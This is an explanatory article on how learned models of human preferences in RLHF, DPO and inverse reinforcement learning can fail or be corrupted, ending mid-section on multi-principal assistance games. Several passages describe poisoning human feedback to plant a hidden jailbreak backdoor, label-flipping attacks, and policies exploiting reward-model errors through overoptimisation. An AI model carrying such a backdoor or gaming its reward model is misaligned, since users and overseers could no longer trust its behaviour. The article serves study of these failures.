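# How learned models of human preferences can be corrupted or deceived

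## How AI systems learn what people approve of

A human model is the part of an AI system that predicts what people want, approve of or would choose. Developers fit it to evidence about people, such as the answers that paid raters preferred or the roads that drivers took, and then use its predictions to train the rest of the system. This method shapes much of how chatbots respond, and map services use it to choose routes. Because the system learns from an estimate of human judgement, errors in the estimate carry over into its behaviour. Some errors arise by accident, because people choose inconsistently or engineers make wrong assumptions about how people choose. People can also cause or exploit errors deliberately. A rater may skew their answers to get a chatbot more to their liking, a saboteur may corrupt the training data, or someone may search for inputs about which the finished model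 predicts wrongly.

Much of the mathematics comes from economics. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces a line from the economist Daniel McFadden's models of choice in the 1970s, through a 2008 method for learning from demonstrations, to a 2023 method for training language models on comparisons. All of them share the idea that a person tends to choose the option they value more, though not every time, and that how often they choose it shows how much more they value it.

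### Why designers do not simply write the goal down

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. In chess the reward is easy to state: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw (Rawat and Rust, 2026, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Programs that learned chess by playing against themselves became stronger than any human. Rawat and Rust contrast chess with two chores that Christiano and colleagues raised in 2017, cleaning a table and scrambling an egg, for which nobody has a reward formula. A rule that counted square centimetres of wiped surface would give the maximum reward to a robot that wiped the whole table, even if it swept the plates onto the floor.

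Written answers are even harder to score with a formula. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. Another gives much the same advice but first acknowledges the stress. Most readers know which reply they would rather receive, but almost nobody could write a loss function (the formula whose value training reduces) that ranked these two replies correctly, along with every other pair of replies to every other message. Lambert's case for comparisons is that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can produce a good one.

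Developers write the goal down when a program can check the result, as with mathematics problems that have a known solution. Lambert treats training on these verifiable rewards and training on human preferences as separate parts of modern practice. Developers use a learned model of human preferences for what no program can check, including most questions of tone and much of what companies mean by safety.

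### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of outputs to train a model that predicts their preferences, then trains a second model to produce outputs that the first scores highly. Christiano and colleagues demonstrated the method on Atari games in 2017, and OpenAI's InstructGPT established its use for chatbots in 2022.

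Developers start with a language model that they have already trained on worked examples to follow instructions. This model is called a policy, a rule that turns a prompt into an answer. A program gives the policy a prompt and draws two answers. An annotator, a person who compares or rates outputs for training, marks the better one. Lambert advises drawing the answers from the model in training or its close relatives, because models write in different ways and comparisons of another model's output are less useful. Some interfaces let the annotator rate how much better the chosen answer is, on a scale of five or eight points, but developers usually keep only the choice itself. If both answers contain errors, the annotator picks the less bad one, and the dataset records this preference like any other.

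Next the developers fit the reward model, a human model that gives an output a number. It is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that produces one score instead of text. To connect scores with choices, they use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each option has a hidden strength, and that its chance of winning a comparison equals its share of the two strengths combined. If each strength is the exponential of a reward r, the chance of preferring A to B is

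P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. Equal rewards mean an even split. Only the gap matters: adding ten to both rewards leaves the probability where it was.

Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison the loss is

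loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

which is about 0.69 when the two answers tie, falls towards zero as the chosen answer pulls ahead, and climbs steadily when the rejected answer has the higher score.

If 100 people compare A with B and 70 prefer A, the total loss is −70 log σ(d) − 30 log σ(−d), where d is A's reward minus B's and σ is the logistic function. The loss is lowest when σ(d) = 0.7, which gives d = ln(70/30), or about 0.85. An even vote would give a gap of zero. A unanimous vote for A would give no finite gap, because increasing d would always lower the loss.

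Real datasets seldom contain a hundred votes on one pair. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which a single annotator wrote each prompt and ranked its two answers. A reward model can learn from one ranking per pair because it pools information across pairs. In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026) write the score as a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the prompt and answer. A comparison between two recipes therefore also changes the scores of other recipes with similar features. This lets a reward model score answers that no person has read, but it also means a bad label can distort the scores of answers outside its own pair.

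Finally the developers train the policy. It writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − τ × D(new policy, starting policy)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new policy has drifted from the old one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the new policy's answers. The number τ sets how heavily drift is penalised. Developers need the penalty because the reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it learned from. Rawat warns that without the penalty, the policy reaches high scores through degenerate answers that exploit the reward model's inaccuracies. The general problem is overoptimisation, which is training so hard against a reward model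 that its score rises while true quality falls.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/τ), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose the reward gap is 0.85, as before, and the starting policy wrote A and B equally often and nothing else. With τ = 1, the trained policy writes A 70 per cent of the time, which matches the vote. With τ = 0.5 it writes A 84 per cent of the time, and with τ = 0.1, 99.98 per cent. A weak penalty therefore turns a 70–30 division of opinion into near-unanimity in the output, even when the data contain no errors.

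### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, does away with the separate reward model. It runs the formula for the best policy backwards. If an answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(r/τ), rescaled, then anyone who knows both probabilities can work out the reward:

r(answer) = τ × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

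The Bradley–Terry model needs only the gap between two answers to the same prompt, so the prompt term cancels. What is left is a loss with the policy's own probabilities in the place of the rewards:

loss = −log σ(τ × [log-ratio of chosen answer − log-ratio of rejected answer])

where the log-ratio is the logarithm of new probability over old. Developers can minimise this by ordinary supervised training on the stored comparisons, with no reinforcement learning. In the 70-of-100 example, the minimum lies where τ times the difference in log-ratios equals 0.85, the same gap as before.

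DPO therefore combines reward fitting and policy training into one stage but keeps the same assumptions about people. Rawat argues that when people disagree, pooling their comparisons raises the question of whose preferences count, and that removing the explicit reward model doesn't answer it.

### Inferring preferences from behaviour

Annotators answer questions about what they prefer, but often the only evidence of people's preferences is what they did. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the observed behaviour of people called demonstrators, who may not know that their behaviour is being used this way. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives expert helicopter pilots and shoppers redeeming coupons as examples. A planner can use the reward function to work out what to do in situations the demonstrators never faced. Copying their behaviour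 would be simpler, but it would give no guidance in those situations.

The best-known form, maximum-entropy IRL, comes from Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who wanted to predict the routes of taxi drivers. They faced an awkward ambiguity. Many rewards explain the same trips, and a reward of zero everywhere explains all of them, since it makes every route as good as every other. Drivers also take imperfect routes. So Ziebart and colleagues described each route by features, such as miles of each type of road and the number of left turns, gave every feature a weight, and assumed

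P(route) ∝ exp(sum of weight × feature)

A route's probability increases exponentially with its reward, so routes with equal reward are equally likely. When there are only two routes, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The learner fits the weights by matching averages. Suppose drivers cover 8 miles of motorway on an average trip and the current weights predict 5. The learner raises the weight on motorway miles, adjusts the weights on the other features in the same way, and repeats until the predicted averages match the observed ones. Many distributions of routes would match them. The method chooses the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread out, because it adds no preference that the averages do not require. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives an equivalent interpretation in which the person maximises reward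 plus a bonus for varying their choices.

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, who covered more than 100,000 miles in twelve weeks. On trips held back from training, the predicted route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took. For a planner that looked for the fastest route, the figure was 72.4 per cent. Google Maps has since applied IRL on a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust report that its model has 360 million parameters, used data from 110 million trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

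A model can predict people's choices accurately without identifying what they value. Rawat and Rust show this by using the logarithm of each observed choice probability as the reward. This reward fits the choices perfectly, but it is wrong because it mixes what a person valued about a step with what they expected to follow from it. The mistake does no harm while the environment stays the same. But if a bridge closes, two rewards that fitted a traveller's past trips equally well can predict different detours. This ambiguity arises even when everyone is honest and the assumed choice rule is correct. More varied evidence can reduce it. Under the right conditions, observing the same person in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant.

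### Who supplies the comparisons today

Professional annotators, employed by AI companies or hired through data vendors, produce the datasets behind the most popular language models. In Lambert's description of a purchase from a vendor, the two sides agree on detailed written instructions, and the vendor delivers weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The buyer expects to discard more data from the early batches than from the later ones. Such a contract costs around half a million dollars, which is considered small. Teams that can't afford one often use public datasets. The largest recent ones with human labels are NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference.

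Users also supply labels. ChatGPT, for example, sometimes shows a user two answers to the same question and asks which is better. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, point out that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions, but have no incentive to judge carefully, and that the platform has few ways to check their judgments.

The remaining source is other AI models. According to Lambert, academic studies find that AI-generated preferences perform about as well as human ones, yet the leading companies still guard their human data as a competitive asset, and outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI data the latest models use. Rawat notes that when a model does the labelling, the preferences trace back to whatever shaped that model, such as its own training data or a developer's list of written principles, rather than to a sample of people.

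### Five ways the human model can fail

Each of these sources can go wrong, and a model of human preferences can fail even when developers fitted it to good data. It matters who causes a failure, because a remedy for one kind can be useless against another.

| Failure | Who acts | What they control | What they want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Careless or tired annotators and demonstrators | Their own labels or actions | Nothing in particular |
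| Misspecification | Designers, who choose the assumptions about people | The assumed link between preferences and behaviour | An accurate human model |
| Strategic misreporting | An annotator or demonstrator with a stake in the result | Their own labels or actions | A system that suits their real preferences better than honesty would make it |
| Poisoning | A saboteur with access to the training data | Some labels, and sometimes prompts or answers | A behaviour of their own choosing, often a hidden one |
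| Adversarial inputs | Anyone who can search for the finished model's mistakes, or the training process itself | Inputs only | A score that people's judgement would not support |

Random noise in people's choices favours neither answer. Cai and Li model it with an attentiveness level η between 0 and 1. If a share p of the population prefers answer A, a user picks A with probability 1/2 + η(p − 1/2). A user with η = 1 picks A with probability p, and a user with η = 0 picks at random. If p is 70 per cent and η is 0.5, the user picks A 60 per cent of the time. The estimated reward gap between the answers is then too small, but A still ranks higher, and more labels make that ranking more certain.

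Misspecification is a mismatch between how people behave and how the learner assumes they behave, and more data does not help. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) identifies the usual assumption as noisy rationality, which means that people take better actions with higher probability. The paper gives the example of someone steering a robotic arm with unfamiliar controls. The arm moves the wrong way, and a learner that assumes competence infers that the person wanted it to go there. Similarly, if annotators comparing answers skim and favour the longer one, a learner that assumes every choice reflects quality will conclude that longer answers are better. Strictly speaking, a user who chooses by coin toss also breaks the Bradley–Terry assumption, but those errors tend to cancel out, whereas errors from skimming add up because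 they favour longer answers.

In strategic misreporting, a person understands the question and deliberately gives a false answer. A resident of a quiet street might take a detour every morning so that a route planner does not learn the shortcut past their house. An annotator who wants a slightly more formal chatbot, and expects colleagues' ratings to make it less formal, might mark down every informal answer, including some they preferred. Such people misstate their preferences because, under the learning rule, doing so brings the system closer to what they really want. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting.

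Poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a system learns, may look identical in the dataset to strategic annotation. But a strategic annotator would be content if the designers simply adopted their taste, while a poisoner has a goal that no honest statement of taste would achieve. Kusaka and colleagues assume an attacker who works as an annotator and can only choose which answer is recorded as preferred. Reversing that record while leaving both answers unchanged is called a label flip. Rando and Tramèr assume annotators who also write the prompts. Their attacker wants to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a chosen signal is present, and to have the system behave normally otherwise so that nobody notices.

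An adversarial input is one found by searching for cases that a fitted model scores wrongly, such as a worthless answer that gets a high reward. Finding one requires no access to the training data. The searcher may be an attacker, or a tester whom the developers hired to find the weak points first. Training a policy against a reward model is also a search for high-scoring answers, so it can turn up such mistakes even when everyone involved wants the system to be good.

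### A hard case: the sincere minority

Suppose A is a blunt reply to a question about lending money to a relative, and B is a tactful one. One of the 30 people who preferred B read the replies carefully and thinks tact matters more. Most of the other annotators disagree with her. Has anything failed, and if so, what?

This annotator's label states what she believes and she has no further aim, so she is not misreporting or poisoning the data. Asking every annotator the same question again would show that she is not a source of random noise either. If all 100 annotators chose A at random with probability 0.7, each would repeat their first choice only 58 per cent of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). If 70 firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B, all of them would repeat it. The original vote is 70–30 in both cases, so one label per person is not enough to distinguish the two populations.

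The remaining problem is misspecification, for which the designers are responsible. A standard reward model gives each answer a single score, as if everyone shared one ranking and departed from it only by accident. This does no visible harm on a single pair, since a score gap of 0.85 fits the vote exactly. Over many pairs, however, groups with different rankings can produce circular majorities, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of single scores can reproduce. Rawat describes fitting pooled comparisons as in effect applying a hidden voting rule that nobody chose openly. Lambert lists whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal among the field's open questions.

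Under Cai and Li's formula, a user's rate of choosing the generally preferred model must lie between one half and the population's rate. If one of the most careful users consistently chooses against the majority, her rate falls below one half, her best-fitting attentiveness is zero, and a filter for careless users discards her. Cai and Li suggest clustering users whose average preferences differ, but this would help her only if the platform could recognise her group.

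Companies pay professional annotators like her to apply written guidelines, and Lambert asks whether they follow the instructions or their own values. If the guidelines call for bluntness and she sincerely prefers the tactful answer, labeling it as better is still a mistake at her job. If she learns that the majority always outvotes her, and starts to mark tactful answers as better even where she finds them worse, she is misreporting strategically. The designers would have trouble noticing the change. A saboteur with orders to promote tactful answers could also submit the same labels, so telling the two apart takes evidence from outside the comparisons about who the annotators are and what they stand to gain.

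## Errors in the assumed model of human behaviour

A demonstrator can mislead a learner on purpose or, like the person struggling with the unfamiliar robotic arm, by accident. Designers can build a better model of how people make mistakes, but they always need some model, and even a nearly correct one doesn't always lead to a nearly correct reward.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) models a person as a reward function and a planner. The planner turns the reward function into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. A learner must infer both the reward function and the planner from behaviour alone.

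They give the example of a poker player, Alice, who has a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat it only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, which means she stays in and the better hand takes the money. Perhaps she wants the money and is judging Bob's hand by the odds. Or perhaps she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, and has taken his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. The reward functions for these two motives are exact opposites, but both explain the call.

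Watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards would help, but if she then folds a winning hand, she may want Bob to win, or she may want money and be bad at poker. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that this problem remains even if the learner knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because the person's planner, which turns rewards into behaviour, could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour. This ambiguity is worse than in the example of the traveller's closed bridge, where more varied evidence could help because the learner already had the correct choice rule. A system that acts for the person without assuming anything about the planner therefore has no safe policy. Whatever it does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes the system's loss at least half of the worst possible loss.

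Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't work for inferring people's preferences from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Some of the shortest explanations are absurd, such as that a person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, or that they are perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they do at every moment. Another explanation reverses the sign of a sensible reward function and has the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. This is about as short as the sensible explanation but gives the person the opposite values. A sensible explanation also has to include a great deal of detail about human error, such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong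 and Mindermann conjecture that sensible explanations are longer than the absurd ones, and give arguments for this. They prove the result about reversed signs for any programming language in which the reversal takes little code.

People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake, and that a learner needs such assumptions too. Noisy rationality is one candidate. Learning the biases from data is harder. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, using demonstrations from several similar tasks, and found it difficult without prior knowledge, according to Hong and colleagues. But in a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, a learner that knew the type of bias sometimes inferred rewards more accurately from biased behaviour than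 from a perfect expert's. One likely reason is that an expert who always takes the best option doesn't show how much better it is.

### How a nearly correct model can go badly wrong

Hong and colleagues ask how accurate the assumed model has to be. They represent the unknown part of the reward function as θ, a number or list of numbers. The learner picks the θ that makes the recorded actions most probable under its assumed model. The reward error is the squared distance between this θ and the true one. The model error is the KL divergence between how the person acts and how the model predicts they will act.

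Hong and colleagues' instability result applies to tasks with continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel. They prove that for any dataset and any assumed model, there is a possible demonstrator who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount, in every situation and for every reward, but whose true θ is far from the inferred one. They state that the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate values. Their construction guarantees only about a quarter of that squared distance, since if the candidates run from 0 to 1 and the learner infers 0.5, the truth can be at most 0.5 away, which is a squared error of 0.25.

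The construction starts from the recorded actions and the θ that the learner infers from them, and takes a distant value as the true θ. The hypothetical person behaves exactly as the model predicts, except that when θ has this distant value, the probability density of their actions rises to the highest level the model ever allows in a narrow window around each recorded action. The recorded actions are then the most likely ones for this person, and a learner that had the windows in its model would infer the true θ. A learner without them infers the original value. With n recorded actions and windows of width δ, the divergence from the model is at most proportional to nδ, so narrowing the windows makes it arbitrarily small.

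In the paper's example, a person chooses a number between 0 and 1. A θ near 0 means they prefer low numbers, and a θ near 1 means they prefer high ones. The dataset contains a single choice, the number 1, so the learner infers a θ near 1. The true θ is near 0, but people with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely to choose numbers extremely close to 1 than the model predicts.

Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. The person's quirks would have to coincide with the exact actions the learner happened to record, and the person would have to favour those actions while hardly ever taking almost identical ones. These ranges of favoured actions are so narrow that their total probability is very small, so a second batch of demonstrations from the same person would almost certainly miss them. The result still rules out any guarantee that rests only on the assumed model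 of human behaviour being close to the truth.

### When a better model gives a better reward

The same paper proves a stability result under an extra assumption called strong log-concavity. Plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c, so it can have only one peak. If this holds for both the person and the model, then

expected squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

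where the average is over the situations that the person actually encounters. If c is 0.5 and the average divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.2. Dividing the divergence by four halves that limit.

The guarantee weakens when comparisons can be lopsided, because c becomes small. In the Bradley–Terry model, where θ is the reward gap between two answers, the curve bends at a rate of σ(θ)(1 − σ(θ)). If no gap is larger than 0.85, which corresponds to a 70–30 vote, c is 0.21 and the multiplier 2/c is about 10. If gaps can reach 5, where the better answer wins more than 99 per cent of the time, c falls below 0.007 and the multiplier rises to about 300.

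Strong log-concavity implies that once an action has become less attractive as θ rises, it can't become more attractive again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues found a simple counterexample, a three-by-three grid in which moving up from the centre is best when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. A move up is therefore consistent with two separate ranges of θ, and a small error in the model could shift an observer's estimate from one to the other.

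They also derive limits for particular biases, and these can be very loose. For example, they represent short-sightedness by a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of waiting. One of their experiments has five actions, a top reward of 3 and an assumed discount factor of 0.98. If the person's real factor is 0.97, the upper limit on the average divergence is 500. The squared reward error in that experiment can't exceed 4 anyway, so the limit provides no useful guarantee.

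The case for optimism therefore rests mostly on the experiments. In the first set, simulated demonstrators crossed an 8-by-4 grid containing lava, a goal worth 3 and a waypoint worth 1. Each move had a 30 per cent chance of going in a different direction. The learner had to infer the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Some demonstrators underestimated the chance of slipping and headed for the goal when the waypoint was safer, which made the goal look too valuable. Others were short-sighted and settled for the waypoint, which made the goal look less valuable. On all three versions of the grid, small divergences came with small reward errors, and the error grew less than proportionally as the divergence increased.

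The second set used Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner had to infer the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 10,000 observations, and Hong and colleagues repeated this with ten independent datasets. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways, and others had stopped training early. The results followed the same pattern as in the first set. The pilots who had stopped training early did not improve while the learner watched them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies the case where the person does improve, and notes that earlier work on imperfect demonstrators assumed fixed behaviour.

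Finally, ten people played a simplified version of the game. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained one policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human. They then started with a model of a near-optimal pilot and gradually mixed in the human policy. As the model came closer to the human policy, the inferred pad position became more accurate, and there was no sign of a small model error causing a large reward error.

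These results are encouraging but narrow. In every test the learner had to infer a single number. The model in the human test also improved in the easiest way, by moving straight towards the truth. A designer who adds one realistic bias to a model but leaves out three others can't count on the model improving so directly.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are less optimistic. They object that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that nobody has shown that it usually holds. They also reject Hong and colleagues' simplifying assumption that the data identify a single true reward, and the use of distance between reward functions to measure error. Rewards of 1 and 0 for two options are far from rewards of 100 and 0, though both rank the options the same way. Rewards of 0.01 and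 0 are very close to rewards of 0 and 0.01, which rank them the opposite way. Skalse and Abate's own measure is based on how reward functions rank policies. It is 0 if the two rankings are identical and 1 if they are exact opposites.

By this standard, misjudging how noisy people are is harmless. In the usual noisy-rationality model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × value), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. If a person chooses A over B 70 per cent of the time, a learner that assumes β = 1 infers that their values differ by 0.85. If β is really 2, the true difference is 0.42. All the inferred values are twice as large as they should be, but their order is right. Skalse and Abate prove that misjudging β is the only kind of error under which the model is certain to recover the correct ranking of all policies. If the designers need only the best policy, the model tolerates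 much more. The person can make mistakes in any pattern, provided that they take every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. A learner that assumes people never make mistakes tolerates no error in that assumption.

An otherwise harmless error in the scale of the rewards can matter in RLHF, because training weighs the reward against the drift penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving τ. In this example, with τ = 1 and a starting policy that writes A and B equally often, doubling the rewards would make the trained policy write A 70 per cent of the time instead of 60.

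Errors about the discount factor, or about what a person's actions lead to, are much more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that however small such an error is, no standard model can guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the true and inferred rewards, and at that distance the two are almost unrelated. This is because some rewards cancel out. Suppose entering a room gives a reward of 900 and leaving it one step later gives a penalty of 1,000. For someone with a discount factor of 0.90, the penalty is equivalent to 900 on entry, so the room makes no difference to their behaviour, and an observer can't tell whether the reward and penalty are part of their reward function. With a discount factor of 0.91, the penalty is equivalent to 910, so entering the room means a net loss of 10. Multiplying both the reward and the penalty by a thousand raises the loss to 10,000, so a tiny error in the discount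 factor can have a very large effect. Such errors are also hard to avoid, because the standard models use a constant discount factor and a large body of behavioural research suggests that people don't discount at a constant rate.

Skalse and Abate also prove that slight errors in recording what a person does can reverse the inferred reward. This proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between everything, so that opposite rewards lead to nearly the same random behaviour. Skalse and Abate consider such people unlikely and suggest excluding very small rewards.

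The two papers disagree less than it seems because they make different assumptions about the reward. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function and look for the worst case, whereas the experiments by Hong and colleagues fix everything about the reward except one number, so it can't vary by adding rewards and penalties that cancel out. Designers who can describe a task with a few well-chosen unknowns have reason to expect that a better model of people will help. But the choice of unknowns is itself an assumption about what people want, and designers can't fully check it against the demonstrations.

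### Annotators without a settled preference

Comparing two finished answers involves no planning, so the discount factor doesn't matter. But training on comparisons does assume that annotators have a preference to report. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that they often don't. It draws on sixty years of survey research, including a 1964 study in which the political scientist Philip Converse found that, on several issues, people's answers to the same question at different times were only weakly related. Many respondents seemed to have no opinion but answered anyway.

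Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' responses into four kinds. In a non-attitude, the annotator has no preference and gives a rating because the task requires one. A constructed preference is a judgment the annotator forms from whatever seems important at that moment. A measurement artefact occurs when the annotator misunderstands the task or does not read the answer. The rest are genuine preferences. Ghafouri and colleagues propose telling the four apart by asking the same question later, in different words, or with the options in a different order, and by checking whether an annotator takes similar positions on related questions.

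The researchers tried this on PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which one annotator had rated the same answer to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. After reviewing these by hand, they judged 25 to be non-attitudes, 14 constructed preferences, 4 artefacts and 1 a genuine but unsettled view. One annotator rated a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could reasonably see as either balanced or evasive. Because the researchers looked only at contradictory ratings, these figures don't show how common non-attitudes are overall.

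In a second dataset, PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated how harmful various prompts were. The dataset contains three pairs of prompts that make essentially the same request in different words. In 16.7 per cent of cases, an annotator's two ratings for such a pair were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a rewording of it.

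Ghafouri and colleagues found that these contradictions did not cancel out, as random ones mostly would. They scored each annotator for inconsistency, and the more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful by an average of 13.2 points out of 100. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. In a simulation with panels of five, 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half could vote, and 11 when only the less consistent half could. These reversals don't show that the filtered verdicts are better, because nobody has an independent record of which prompts are harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

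### Whether filtering removes sincere minorities

The PluriHarms analysis calculates an annotator's inconsistency score by dividing the variance of their ratings of different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, by the variance of equally large random samples of their ratings. A low score means that the annotator rates prompts on the same theme similarly. The score doesn't measure whether annotators contradict themselves, because it compares their ratings of different prompts.

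Suppose one annotator rates five privacy prompts at 90, 90, 95, 85 and 90. Another rates them at 10, 15, 80, 10 and 85, because she thinks that looking up public records is fine but tracking a person's movements is not. She might give the same ratings a month later. Comparing these ratings with her other ratings accounts for her use of the whole scale, but the distinctions she draws within the theme still count against her. A filter based on this score could remove her for having a more detailed opinion than the first annotator.

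Some evidence suggests that this happens. The less consistent annotators were also more permissive, so filtering them out removes a point of view along with any noise. The filter would probably not exclude a whole demographic group, since age, education, politics and religion explained very little of the differences in the score. But it could still exclude people with an unusual opinion about harm, who need not belong to the same demographic group.

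Repeating questions is a fairer test. The annotator from the earlier example, who sincerely preferred the tactful reply about lending money, would choose it again and pass. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and estimate that the cheapest version would add $250 to a $5,000 project. However, an annotator with a real but mild preference will often answer differently the second time and fail. The test also can't detect annotators who consistently interpret "helpful" differently from the designers, or who make the same mistake twice because they can't see everything the system did.

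Developers can also use the repeated answers to score questions instead of annotators. If most annotators contradict themselves on a question, developers can rewrite or drop it and keep everyone's answers to the rest.

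## Demonstrators who mislead on purpose

A learner that infers rewards from behaviour usually assumes that people would have behaved the same way if it were not there. That assumption is less likely to hold once people know about the learner. *Collective dynamics of strategic classification* (2025) describes the problem in credit scoring and fraud detection, where users who can anticipate how an algorithm will use their data may change their behaviour to get a better result. More transparent algorithms make this easier.

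Demonstrators have at least three reasons to act differently when others may be learning from their behaviour. They may want the learner to form an accurate model of them, as when someone teaching a robot to cook exaggerates the steps that matter so that the robot notices them. They may want to bias the model in their favour, as when two flatmates who share a robot each exaggerate their own tastes. Or they may want the model to be wrong, as when the driver of a cash van varies the route so that thieves can't work out where the money is going.

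### Teaching by exaggeration

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, compared people who were doing a task with people who were showing someone else how to do it. Their model of a teacher starts from how a person would act if they were only pursuing the goal. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out what an observer would infer from each possible demonstration. The teacher chooses a demonstration with a probability proportional to

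(observer's resulting confidence in the true goal)^α

where a higher α means a more deliberate teacher.

Suppose that of the people walking to a café, half go through the market and half through the park. Of those walking to the library next door, 40 per cent go through the market, 10 per cent go through the park, and the rest take a third route. An observer who starts out thinking both destinations equally likely will be 56 per cent confident that someone is going to the café after seeing them take the market route (0.5/0.9), and 83 per cent confident after seeing them take the park route (0.5/0.6). A teacher going to the café therefore takes the park route 60 per cent of the time if α = 1, and 88 per cent of the time if α = 5.

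Ho and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments with about 60 people each. In the first, participants moved across a small grid to one of three goals. Some earned a bonus for reaching the goal, and others for how well a partner did after watching them. The model predicted that the two groups would take different routes to two of the goals, each of which had three trials. Participants whose bonus depended on a partner took the clearer route in 1.82 of the three trials on average, compared with 1.05 for those rewarded for reaching the goal.

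In the second experiment, participants crossed a grid of coloured tiles, and some colours cost points. Participants who were trying to show which colours were safe took detours over those colours and often looped back over them. They revisited tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for the others. Ho and colleagues gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumed that everyone was simply pursuing the reward. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the participants who were showing, even though their behaviour fitted its assumption less well. However, the researchers had set it up so that no coloured tile could have a positive reward. Without that limit, it might have assigned positive rewards to the tiles that people kept looping over.

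### Pulling a shared system towards oneself

A teacher and a learner who want the same thing are playing an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. A robot acts on a person's behalf but doesn't know at first what the person values. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, extended this to a robot that serves several people, or principals, each with a private reward function. The people give demonstrations, and the robot infers their rewards and then tries to maximise some combination of them, such as the sum or the reward of the worst-off person. Each person's payoff is

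w × (value to them of their own demonstrations) + (1 − w) × (value to them of what the robot does later)

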